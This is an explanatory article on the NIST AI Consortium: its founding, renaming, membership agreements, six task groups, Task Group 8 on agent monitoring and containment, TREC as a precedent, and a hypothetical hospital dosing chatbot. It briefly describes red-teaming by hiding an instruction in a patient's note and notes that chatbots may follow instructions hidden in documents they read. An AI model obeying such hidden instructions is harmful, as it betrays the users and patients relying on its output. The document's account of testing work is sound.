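# Consortia for AI measurement and evaluation standards: how task groups divide the work of testing AI systems

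## AI testing and the consortia that organise it

AI testing means finding out what an AI system can do, how often it fails and whether it suits its intended job. A testing consortium is a group of organisations that develop testing methods together under a shared agreement, usually with a government agency as host. The largest known example is the NIST AI Consortium, hosted by the US government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its members are companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups, and there are more than 280 of them, according to NIST.

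Buyers need shared test methods to compare AI products. For example, a hospital choosing software to summarise patients' notes might find that one seller reports 94 per cent accuracy and another reports 91. The hospital cannot rank the products on those figures if the sellers used different notes, only one counted a missing drug dose as an error, and one let its system try three times and kept the best answer. Shared methods would help sellers too, since customers have little reason to trust a score from a test that the seller designed.

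Governments have the same problem as the hospital, because they also buy AI. According to NIST, its centre for testing advanced AI, CAISI, has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement. Governments also want to know whether a model could help someone break into a network or make a chemical weapon, which an ordinary buyer is unlikely to ask.

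There are few agreed methods for testing AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the NIST notice that founded the consortium, states that organisations needed better ways to evaluate and validate AI systems before they could properly apply NIST's voluntary guide to AI risk. In 2026 the consortium still has a task group dedicated to collecting the gaps and open questions in evaluation science. A task group is a standing subgroup with its own question and expected output.

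### The vocabulary of testing

An AI model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model together with its instructions, filters, databases and interface. US law defines AI in terms of systems. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* reproduces the statutory definition, which covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. The same model can be part of both a hospital's note summariser and a shop's customer service chat, so testing the model alone does not show how either system will behave.

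Evaluation is the broadest testing term, covering any organised attempt to assess how models or systems perform on particular tasks and to compare them. NIST often uses the term TEVV, which stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its design requirements, and validation means checking that it is fit for its intended use. The hospital's summariser might pass verification because it keeps every summary under the specified 200 words, but fail validation because it does so by leaving out drug doses that ward doctors need.

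A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run on many systems to compare their scores. For the summariser, it could be a thousand stored notes and a rule for counting omissions. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, for instance by hiding an instruction in a patient's note and checking whether the summariser follows it. Another laboratory can reproduce a benchmark score, but the score covers only failures the benchmark's designers thought of. Red-teamers can find failures nobody had listed, but it is rarely possible to compare results from teams with different skills and amounts of time.

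### Who may decide what

Five kinds of organisation take part in AI testing. They often appear in the same news story, but their powers differ considerably.

| Body | What it may decide | What lies outside its power |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Which tests to run on its own models, and whether to release them | What counts as a sound test for everyone else |
| Government testing institute, such as CAISI | Which models to examine, how, and what to publish | Making a developer sign a testing agreement |
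| Consortium, such as the NIST AI Consortium | Which measurement methods to develop and recommend | Grading commercial products |
| Standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization | The text of a standard, by agreement among its participants | Making anyone adopt the standard |
| Regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration for medical devices | What a company must do before and after it sells a product | Anything beyond the powers that legislators gave it |

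NIST houses both CAISI and the consortium but regulates nobody. Its page *Super intelligence* describes its guidelines as voluntary and the international standards it supports as voluntary and market-driven. CAISI runs tests itself. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page titled with the centre's current official name, it signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with weights that anyone can download.

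Access to unreleased American models comes through agreements separate from consortium membership. In 2024 the institute that later became CAISI signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The consortium also has no say over release, and a company does not have to pass a test to join it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump issued in June 2026, assigned work on the secure deployment of frontier models (the most capable ones) to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

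### From the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It gave NIST a lot of work on short notice, including guidance on generative AI, on marking AI-made content and on benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities. Two days later, at a summit in Britain, the US government announced an AI Safety Institute under NIST. The day after that, NIST published its call for members of an AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). NIST (2023) announced that it would rely heavily on industry and other outsiders to do the work the order required.

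The founding notice listed nine jobs for the consortium. Some were close to what a measurement agency normally does, such as writing guidelines that could contribute to industry standards, building test environments and developing benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm. Others were less typical, covering workforce skills and how people make sense of AI in different settings.

NIST first asked for letters of interest by 2 December 2023 but accepted them until 15 January 2024. More than 600 organisations sent letters. NIST reported that the consortium had more than 200 members when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced its creation on 8 February 2024, so about a third of the organisations that wrote had joined by then. The organisations whose statements NIST posted at the time included Amazon and Adobe, the model testers METR and Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety, Carnegie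 Mellon University, the Cleveland Clinic, the oil company BP and the State of California.

There is little public information about the consortium after that. Membership rose to more than 280, and NIST stopped taking new letters of interest. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's explanation that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended using the consortium for a measurement science that would promote the development of AI.

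NIST acted on the recommendation on 29 May 2026. It renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium, reorganised it into six task groups and invited new members. NIST said the consortium would now emphasise measurement, innovation and adoption, and listed promoting US-developed AI among its aims. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* interpreted this as another step in the administration's move away from the word "safety". That is a fair reading of the wording, but the tasks fit it less clearly, because one of the six groups works on assessing the risks and impacts of AI, and NIST is restarting the old group on chemical and biological security.

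The vocabulary changed again on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines the new term as the technologies that the existing statute calls artificial intelligence. So the term doesn't imply that any system has passed a threshold of ability, and a page about "super intelligence metrology" describes the same measurement work as before. The order does not affect existing contracts, but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Mondaq raises the possibility of problems if federal wording diverges from the terms in international standards, which would be at least a practical nuisance for a consortium whose drafts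 are meant to end up in those standards.

A less noticed change is in the expertise NIST asks members to bring. The 2023 notice named seventeen kinds, and the version NIST updated on 20 October 2026 names eleven. NIST dropped AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, and added security vulnerabilities. It kept metrology, TEVV, psychometrics and economic analysis. The list describes the expertise NIST invites, which is quite different from what the task groups do, and an organisation good at red-teaming could presumably apply under security vulnerabilities. But the list is the clearest written record of how the consortium's focus has changed.

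### How an organisation joins, and what it signs

Legally, the consortium is a set of parallel contracts between NIST and individual members. Each is a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), which US law provides so that federal laboratories can do research with outside partners. Under a CRADA, the laboratory may contribute staff, facilities and equipment but may not pay the partner, so members participate at their own expense. In July 2026, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* set out the rules for joining.

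1. The organisation sends a letter of interest stating the role it would play, the expertise it would bring and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. The letter must contain nothing proprietary. There is no deadline, and NIST expects to review new letters about twice a year. Its estimate for filling in the form is five minutes.
2. NIST screens and verifies the applicant under internal procedures. Foreign organisations may apply, and one early member, the testing company Citadel AI, is Japanese. Private individuals may not. NIST selects among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis.
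3. A representative with the power to bind the organisation signs the CRADA. Bodies that the law bars from signing one may get a different agreement, at NIST's discretion. Members from the AISIC period need not reapply, but they have to sign an amendment that reflects the new scope.
4. The organisation names in the CRADA every person who will take part. This extends to people who help only informally or for a short time, and to staff who assist with the research without ever dealing with NIST. A new colleague has to wait until NIST returns a signed amendment with their name in it.

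The naming rule lets NIST know who is taking part, which is sensible when members may share unreleased work. It also makes participation awkward for a university group whose students change each term.

The amended CRADA also restricts what members say. It contains one approved statement: the member is collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish a new measurement science, and NIST neither evaluates commercial products under the consortium nor endorses any product or service used. NIST tells members to make no other public statement and warns that it will take "appropriate action" if they do. Members may reshare social media posts about the consortium's work only if NIST was the original source. Members who want to publish an opinion article send the draft to the consortium's staff, who take it to NIST's public affairs office for review and clearance. NIST does not say whether this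 covers every opinion article by a member or only those that touch on the consortium. The second reading is more natural, but a cautious legal department could easily act on the first.

Members wrote their 2024 statements freely, and several read like advertisements, which is an obvious reason for a rule of this sort. Backpack Healthcare, for example, called itself the only paediatric mental health company in the consortium and "poised to leverage its expertise in advanced AI solutions". A reader could conclude that NIST had vouched for the product. A narrower rule against implying endorsement would have dealt with that, but the rule NIST chose also covers criticism. Taken literally, it would prevent a testing organisation from telling the public that a task group had picked a poor method or had stopped meeting.

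NIST describes the six task groups in general terms on its public pages, but only members can see the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes.

### The promise of open and transparent work

These rules fit poorly with how the consortium introduced itself. In the founding notice, NIST promised that its work would be "open and transparent" and would provide a hub for interested parties. The phrase "open and transparent" was still on the consortium's page in 2024, in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) as updated in June 2025, and later on a page that already used the name NIST AI Consortium. The letter-of-interest page of October 2026 keeps the sentence about the hub nearly word for word but omits "open and transparent".

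A phrase missing from one web page is not an announced change of policy, and "open" may only ever have meant open to any organisation that qualified. In that sense NIST has arguably become more open, since it takes letters all year round and encourages foreign applicants. In the ordinary sense, the promise of openness was in doubt well before the phrase was removed. FedScoop reported at the time of the renaming that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that the consortium's activities had been unclear since its founding.

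The CRADA statute allows an agency to protect commercially sensitive results of joint research from disclosure for up to five years, and companies would hardly share unreleased data without that protection. But it does not seem to cover the names of task group members, meeting dates or project titles, which would be of little use to a competitor.

### The case for a consortium, and the conflict of interest

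Why have a consortium at all, when NIST could write test methods with its own staff? The case for it rests on three premises.

One reason to form a consortium is that other organisations have knowledge NIST lacks. Companies know how their models behave in training and in use, and hospitals, banks and city governments know what goes wrong after purchase. NIST asked applicants for expertise, data, models and products because it lacked them. This reason was stronger in 2023 than it is now, at least for models. CAISI gets American models through its own agreements, and it needs no agreement to evaluate a Chinese model with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026. A consortium can still add practical knowledge, particularly from organisations that use AI and have no reason to deal with CAISI.

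Another reason for consortia is economic. A shared test method is a public good, meaning that everyone can use it and one firm's use takes nothing from another's. Each company wants the method to exist but would prefer that a rival paid for it, so companies left alone tend to write private tests that suit themselves. A convenor gets around this by spreading the cost. This supports having a convenor but does not show that it should be a government agency, and industry groups have also done the job.

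NIST also depends on consent, because its methods are voluntary and matter only if developers and buyers choose to use them. People are more likely to use a method they helped to shape and whose reasons they understand. The drawback is that developers will agree more readily to tests that are easier to pass.

The main objection is that the companies under test help to write the test. A developer knows which tasks its models handle well and can sincerely argue that those are the important ones. It can ask for a scoring rule that forgives a common kind of error, or point out the real cost of a demanding procedure until the group drops it. Omissions are the hardest to catch afterwards, because the finished document doesn't show which tests someone persuaded the group to leave out. Large developers can also afford to send staff to every meeting, which a small charity cannot.

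NIST's defenders point out that its consortium writes testing methods and does not grade products, so no member grades its own work there. This removes the most serious conflict of interest, but it does less about the risk that members will help write a lenient method, which would produce lenient grades no matter who applied it.

Defenders of the consortium can also point to its membership. It includes Amazon, a hospital, METR and a state government, so it is not a trade association, and rival developers have good reason to object if one of them skews a benchmark in its own favour. But rivals will not object to something that suits them all, such as a low bar. The consortium depends on its testers, academics and users to do that, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them attend a given task group or whether the group listens to them. NIST's secrecy about this is damaging because the information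 would be the best evidence for answering the charge of capture.

Another reply is that NIST keeps control, because it chooses the members and focus areas and runs the process. This protects the work from companies but exposes it to politics. NIST states that the consortium's activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities", and the history above consists largely of such changes. CAISI's position has been shifting in the same direction. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information relayed by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

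Some object that consortium members could bend test methods in their own favour. The most persuasive reply is that developers would otherwise go on writing tests alone, without hospitals and universities, and a method that interested parties have argued over is probably better than one nobody argued over. The objection is therefore stronger against a closed consortium than against having a consortium at all. NIST could answer much of it by publishing who sat in each group, what drafts they considered and where they disagreed. So far there is no public evidence that any member bent a method in its own favour, but there is also no public record in which such evidence could appear.

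### Other ways of organising the work

Governments can also deal with one organisation at a time instead of through a consortium. CAISI's agreements with developers work this way, as does its separate CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit. Two-party agreements suit the testing of unreleased models because only one company's secrets are at stake. They produce no common method unless the agency applies what it learns from one partner to its work with the next.

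The newest American arrangement leaves most of the work of testing AI systems to their developers. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that they committed to several layers of control, including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, and agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the official in charge, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such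 a body writes rules for its own industry and disciplines members who break them, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for American stockbrokers.

The accord's signatories promised to take action on their own models, whereas nothing in NIST's published membership rules obliges a consortium member to use the methods the consortium develops. But the accord consists of six companies, with no hospital, university or independent tester, so it lacks the mix of members that reduces the conflict of interest in the consortium. The main check on that conflict is the outside auditor, and the value of an audit depends on who picks the auditor and which method the auditor uses.

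Other countries have attached outside partners to a government institute more loosely. South Korea launched a consortium of companies, universities and research bodies when it opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024. This arrangement resembles the American one of 2024 on a smaller scale. Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, uses working groups, with subgroups for fields such as healthcare and robotics. Dividing the work by field brings in people who can recognise a failure in a hospital or factory, but it gives less attention to general questions of measurement that apply across industries.

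MLCommons is a non-profit consortium that chip makers, cloud companies and academics set up in 2020 without a government host. Its members first agreed on benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware, where every manufacturer wanted a comparison that customers would believe. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that scores chat models on how they respond to hazardous requests, and published grades for named products. The NIST AI Consortium rules out publishing such grades itself. A hospital choosing between two sellers could use a published grade immediately, but it would have to trust a consortium whose members include companies that sell the kinds of products being graded.

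## Task groups and the ways of dividing the work

A consortium of more than 280 organisations is too large to write a test method as a single group, so it splits its members into task groups, each with an expected output such as a template or a draft standard. The consortium at NIST worked in five areas in 2024, and in May 2026 NIST divided the work differently, among six groups. The division matters because a problem that falls between two groups may get no attention.

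Task groups are easy to confuse with other bodies that bring experts together to work on AI testing, such as standards committees. A NIST task group can write a complete draft, but a standards committee decides whether the draft becomes a standard. On the main international committee for AI standards, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run jointly, national delegations vote on each text.

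A test campaign tests actual systems and ends when the results are in. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports on a campaign called the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A task group may prepare tools for a campaign without running it, as one of the six groups does for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.

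An agency team consists of government staff. One example is the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, which NIST (2026) described in a slide presentation in March. CAISI chairs it, and the other members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the energy, defence and homeland security departments. No company or university belongs to it. The members pool expertise to evaluate models and pass the findings to other national security offices.

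NIST has also run public working groups, including one on generative AI that worked in a virtual workspace. According to NIST, that group limited itself to four topics: governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (the record of where a picture or text came from). NIST called the process open and transparent. A consortium task group, by contrast, admits only named people from organisations that have signed an agreement.

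In the March slides, NIST credited draft guidelines on automated evaluation to CAISI and evaluation campaigns to its Information Technology Laboratory, but it credited no publication to the consortium.

### TREC, the older model

NIST was dividing up the testing of software decades before it had an AI consortium. In 1992, it and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) to test programs that search large collections of documents. Until then, researchers had mostly tested their methods on collections of a few thousand documents, and laboratories used different collections. Nobody could say with much confidence whose method was better, or whether any would work on a large archive.

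In TREC, NIST sent every participant the same several hundred thousand documents and the same search requests. Participants ran their own systems and returned a ranked list of documents for each request. NIST could not pay people to read the whole collection for every request, so it pooled the highest-ranked documents from the submissions, typically the top hundred from each, and its assessors judged those. If 40 systems each submitted a hundred documents for a request, the assessors had at most 4,000 to read, and fewer in practice because the lists overlapped. Any document outside the pool counted as irrelevant. NIST then scored every system against the same judgements.

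From the mid-1990s the organisers split TREC into yearly tracks. Each track covered one kind of searching and had its own coordinators, data and participants. Separate tracks covered answering questions directly instead of listing documents, filtering spam, and finding evidence in lawsuits. A programme committee chose the tracks each year, so it could quickly add one for a new problem and drop one whose problem was exhausted. The original search task ended after 1999, when scores had levelled off.

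Search systems became roughly twice as effective in TREC's first six years. Researchers at Cornell University showed this by running successive versions of their own system on the same sets of requests, which ruled out easier requests as the explanation. In 2010 the research institute RTI International, in a study NIST commissioned, estimated that each dollar spent on TREC had returned more than three dollars in benefits to search researchers. That estimate is less certain than the Cornell finding because it rests partly on what researchers said TREC was worth to them. Two of TREC's tracks, one for searching across languages and one for video, grew into separate evaluation programmes, and the cross-language programme moved to Europe.

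TREC's organisers divided the work by subject, and nearly every track produced a collection, a set of requests and a set of judgements that later researchers could reuse. NIST's AI task groups have no such common form of output, and what they produce ranges from templates to shared insights. A campaign such as the AI Technology Evaluation resembles TREC more closely in this respect. ExecutiveGov describes it as using sequestered data, meaning test data that NIST keeps away from developers.

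### Five areas in 2024

The consortium, then called AISIC, held its first in-person meeting at the University of Maryland in December 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, members had been working in five areas: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (text, images, sound or video that AI has made or altered), evaluations of what models can do, red-teaming, and model safety and security.

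Several of these areas match the jobs that President Biden's 2023 executive order had given NIST, so the division made sense for an agency with deadlines to meet. But the areas overlapped. Red-teaming is one way to evaluate a model and also to check its security, so a team that tried to trick a model into revealing private data could have reported to any of three areas.

The work members presented also did not match the areas very well. One presentation, on a voluntary template for reporting on risk management based on NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, fits the first area. Another, on the misuse of models in chemistry and biology, covered assessing capabilities, working out who might misuse a model and how, and choosing evaluation methods. That is a subject area that cuts across evaluations, red-teaming and security. A third dealt with safeguards against the deliberate misuse of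 models that companies offer as a service. NIST's highlights included nothing on synthetic content, though members may still have worked on it.

NIST's public summary of this meeting also means that FedScoop's report of missing records was slightly overstated. But the summary leaves out the names of the members who did the work.

### Six groups in 2026

NIST built the new division around groups with more specific tasks. The matches to AISIC's areas in the last column are approximate, since NIST has not published a mapping between the groups and those areas.

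| Task group, May 2026 | What it is to provide | What defines the group | Nearest AISIC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI TEVV Zero Draft | A preliminary standard on testing, for a private standards body to finish | Output | Evaluations |
| AI Documentation Cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | Output | Risk management for generative AI |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A tool kit for use with ARIA | Method | Evaluations |
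| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A prioritised account of gaps, barriers and open questions | Method | Evaluations |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared insights on testing in this field | Subject area | None; AISIC had a task group on this subject |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to reduce four weaknesses of language models | Partner agency | Red-teaming; safety and security |

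BENGAL's partner is the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The group covers four weaknesses of language models, which are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and susceptibility to attack. Its stated aim is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, so it exists because of those analysts' needs. Without IARPA, its four topics would probably be split among separate groups.

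AISIC's areas were mostly topics, so a member could tell from an area's name what people in it would discuss. With several of the 2026 groups, a member can tell what the group is supposed to produce. This makes progress easier to judge, because anyone can check whether a promised draft standard was delivered. But NIST defined some groups by output and others by method, subject or partner, so a single job can belong to several groups, which would happen less often if the work were divided only by subject. For example, writing up a test of a model's knowledge of chemistry could fall to the chemistry group, the documentation group or the group drafting the testing standard.

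Synthetic content no longer has its own task group. NIST still does at least some of this work itself. Its March slides include deepfakes in one of its evaluation programmes and describe a separate project to benchmark the tools forensic examiners use to detect them.

The consortium's official scope covers more than its task groups do. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice, lists thirteen focus areas, including healthcare, energy, agriculture, law enforcement, privacy engineering, authenticating digital content and monitoring after deployment. Only two of the thirteen (chemistry and biology, and evaluation methods) had an obvious task group at the start. Confusingly, NIST's July FAQ used "focus areas" to mean the six task groups. PolicyRisk also reports that NIST may set up separate groups for national security research, choose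 their members at its sole discretion and impose extra security requirements on them.

NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, so the six groups have had only a few months to work.

### Agents and Task Group 8

The six-group plan needed an addition within months because none of the groups focused on evaluating AI agents. An agent acts through tools, for example by browsing the web, running code or sending messages, and may work for hours on one assignment. Evaluating an agent means examining its actions as well as its final answer.

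In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor and NIST hosted a workshop of the AISIC consortium, where about 140 experts tried to classify the tools that agents use. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* lists seven proposed ways of sorting them: by function, by what the tool can access, by risk, by reliability, by form (such as text or commands to a robot), by how easily people can monitor the tool, and by how much discretion the agent has. Participants did not settle on one. Some suggested combining several, because classifying a tool by risk, unlike classifying it by function, depends on where the agent is deployed.

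NIST then published two classifications based on the discussion. One sorts tools by whether they help an agent perceive, reason or act. The other sorts them by what they may change and whether the agent works in a trusted environment, so it separates a research agent reading the open web from a coding agent that can alter files in a trusted store. Classifying tools is difficult for the same reason as dividing work into task groups. There are several sensible ways to do it, and the best one depends on what the user wants to do with the result.

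The new group, Task Group 8, covers agent capabilities, monitoring and containment. Containment means keeping an agent within the limits its operator has set. MeriTalk reports that the group is for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks, and that they would discuss the challenges of responding to incidents. The plan for the group appears in a NIST report on a May 2026 workshop about AI incidents. More than 400 people attended the workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which says the report covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks by outsiders.

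It is not entirely clear when the group started. MeriTalk's summary of the report says NIST "plans to convene" it. But according to ExecutiveGov, its members had already given feedback on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI, which NIST issued with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The most likely explanation is that NIST wrote the report before the group began work. The feedback is one of the few publicly known contributions by a task group of the renamed consortium. CAISI and its two partner agencies wrote the practices, and the public does not know what the members suggested or whether it changed anything.

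Task Group 7 has no public description. NIST's July FAQ covers only six groups, and neither MeriTalk nor ExecutiveGov mentions a seventh. NIST may have planned the group but not announced it, or may disclose it only to members.

### Explanations for the change of scope

The task groups changed, and so did NIST's stated purpose for the consortium and the expertise it asks members to bring. The October 2026 list of expertise no longer includes safety, fairness, red-teaming or socio-technical methods, which study how people and institutions use a technology. The list has no version history, so it does not show whether NIST removed those terms in May, when it renamed the consortium, or at another time.

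NIST presents the change as an expansion. In the FAQ, it says much of the earlier work will continue and that it hopes to "refine and expand" the focus on measurement, standards, innovation, investment, security and economically beneficial adoption. In the May notice, NIST (2026) cited three authorities for the new scope: a 2020 law on AI research, President Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and the AI Action Plan. Because the 2020 law is older than the consortium, the measurement work has some legal basis that does not depend on either president's policy.

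Press accounts put more weight on politics. FedScoop saw a retreat from the word "safety", while The National traced the new name to the 2024 Republican platform, which promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Political pressure was visible a year before the renaming, when *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that a presidential directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners, and that this raised questions about how NIST would study AI.

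NIST's own wording supports the press reading. Its 2023 notice gave four reasons for expanding its measurement work with outside help: managing the broad risks of AI, protecting the public and the planet, reducing market uncertainty and encouraging innovation. In the 2026 announcement, a statement by NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, repeats that sentence almost word for word but keeps only innovation from the four reasons.

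The return of the chemistry and biology group is one sign that the groups' tasks have changed less than the language. Under the Action Plan, NIST is to remove references to misinformation from its AI risk guide, but misinformation is the first of BENGAL's four topics, and "bias" is the first word of the group's name.

The consortium also lost some work, which is clearer when its six groups are compared with the nine jobs NIST gave it in 2023. The zero-draft group still covers guidelines that feed into industry standards, and the chemistry and biology group partly covers harmful capabilities. None of the six groups has the job of developing guidance on workforce skills, authenticating digital content or studying how people make sense of AI. The work that disappeared was mostly about people, and the list of expertise also lost the most in this area. NIST and its critics are therefore both partly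 right, because much of the technical work continued while the social side shrank.

### A hospital chatbot and the six groups

To see how the division works in practice, suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that answers staff questions about drug doses using the hospital's dosing tables. A nurse asks how much of a drug to give a child who weighs 18 kilograms. The table lists 15 milligrams per kilogram, so the right answer is 270 milligrams. NIST has not published an example like this, and what follows is an estimate, based on each group's remit, of what its output could offer.

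The zero-draft group would help the hospital and the seller plan the tests. Verification might mean putting 500 stored questions to the chatbot and checking the answers against the tables. Validation might mean watching nurses use it during a simulated shift, when they type in a hurry and leave out the patient's weight. A standard could specify what both kinds of test should include. The hospital would still have to decide what error rate to accept.

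The annotation group deals with the next step, labelling the wrong answers. An answer of 2,700 milligrams is plainly dangerous. An answer that gives the correct single dose but leaves out the daily maximum is harder to classify, and two pharmacists could easily disagree. If one labels 10 of the 500 answers as dangerous and the other labels 25, the chatbot's rate of dangerous answers is 2 per cent by the first count and 5 per cent by the second. A good tool kit would supply definitions, instructions and a procedure for settling such disagreements.

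The hospital might also ask whether a high score on pharmacy exam questions predicts how well the system answers misspelt questions from a busy ward. It could take this question to the evaluation and measurement methods group, which would weigh it against open questions from banks, universities and software companies. The group's task is to identify and prioritise gaps, so the hospital is unlikely to get an answer soon.

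BENGAL works with an intelligence agency, but the four weaknesses it studies would all matter on a hospital ward. A chatbot there could invent a dose, reveal one patient's details while answering a question about another, make a multiplication error, or follow an instruction hidden in a document it reads. Techniques that reduce these failures for analysts may well work in hospitals too, but the group has no particular reason to check.

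The documentation group would give the hospital cards, which are short, structured descriptions of the data, the model, the whole system and the tests. These could be the most immediately useful output. A pharmacist reading them might find that the seller last updated its reference data two years ago, or that it never tested the system on questions about children.

The chemical and biological security group would contribute very little, since a dosing chatbot is an unlikely tool for making weapons. But its advice on preventing misuse could still affect the hospital, because developers who follow it may filter out questions about poisonous amounts of a substance. A doctor treating an overdose needs that information, and security specialists might not think of this unless someone from a hospital takes part.

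The zero-draft group and the documentation group would both have a claim to decide what is recorded about tests. A testing standard normally specifies what testers must report, and NIST has asked the documentation group for a template on testing. If the draft standard requires separate error rates for adults and children but the template has a single box for accuracy, a seller could fill in the template properly and still leave out what the standard requires. The overlap is evident in the published remits, so the two groups could deal with it early.

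Some questions would not belong to any group. One is whether nurses check the chatbot's answers or trust them after a month without mistakes. The annotation group might touch on this through ARIA, but NIST no longer asks members for expertise in human-AI teaming. Another is what happens when the hospital changes a dosing table and the chatbot keeps using the old one. Monitoring after deployment is one of the thirteen focus areas, and CAISI has published a document on it, but none of the six groups has it as a task. Healthcare is also a focus area, but the healthcare event in NIST's March slides was a round table on barriers to adoption, which NIST held jointly with the White House science office outside the consortium's groups.

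If the hospital also lets the chatbot order drugs from the pharmacy, the chatbot becomes an agent, and monitoring what it does becomes urgent. Task Group 8 is for organisations working with highly capable agents on long tasks, so a simple ordering assistant could fall outside the group's main focus even though it could cause serious harm.

### Weighing specialised groups against gaps and duplication

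Specialised groups make better use of members' time, since a microbiologist can work on biological testing instead of the layout of a template. Small groups agree on a text more easily, and in sensitive fields they limit how many people see the test material. A group with one defined output is easier to hold to account than a group assigned an area such as "model safety and security", in which nearly any activity counts as progress.

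Duplication is the less serious of the two problems. Two groups that separately define a dangerous error may find that they disagree, and it is better to learn that before a standard is final. Duplication does harm when both definitions are published and sellers can choose the one that is easier to meet. It also uses up members' time. If each of the six groups met for two hours a month and expected two hours of preparation, following all of them would take three working days a month. A hospital with one pharmacist who understands software will probably pick one group, and the developers' staff may then be the only people who hear the discussion in all six. Adding groups can therefore give more influence to the companies whose products are being tested, even if NIST treats every member equally.

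Gaps are worse because nobody is responsible for noticing them. The evaluation and measurement methods group collects views from many sectors, but its remit is gaps in evaluation science. Whether nurses trust a chatbot too much is partly a scientific question, but the lack of a group to study it is an administrative problem, which a technical group may reasonably leave to NIST.

Dividing the work by field, as in Japan, would close the hospital's gaps, but a healthcare group and a banking group would probably label errors differently. NIST's single annotation group avoids that problem, but NIST's approach includes hardly anything that adapts the general methods to a particular place of use.

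NIST could reduce that weakness without creating thirteen more groups. It could ask every group what it would contribute to testing each of a few ordinary products, such as a dosing chatbot. Overlaps and omissions would show up within a meeting or two, and NIST could publish the answers without revealing anything confidential. It could also review the list of groups every year, as TREC does. NIST is willing to add a group for a new kind of system, as it did with Task Group 8, but it has not said how it would decide to close one.

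## Metrology: what an AI test measures

The consortium's stated goal is "a new measurement science" for AI. Measurement already has a science, metrology, which deals with units, instruments and the reasons for trusting a reading. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper calling for new ways to study AI's real-world effects, distinguishes measurement from evaluation. Measuring something means giving it a number or category that describes one of its attributes, and evaluating means putting that result into context. For example, a score of 94 per cent is a measurement, and judging that score good enough for a hospital ward is an evaluation.

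### Weighing a bag of flour

Suppose a shopkeeper puts a bag of flour on a scale and the display shows 1,003 grams. The quantity the shopkeeper wants to know, which metrologists call the measurand, is the mass of the flour. A strict definition would also mention the paper bag, which has its own weight, and the humidity, because flour gains weight in damp air.

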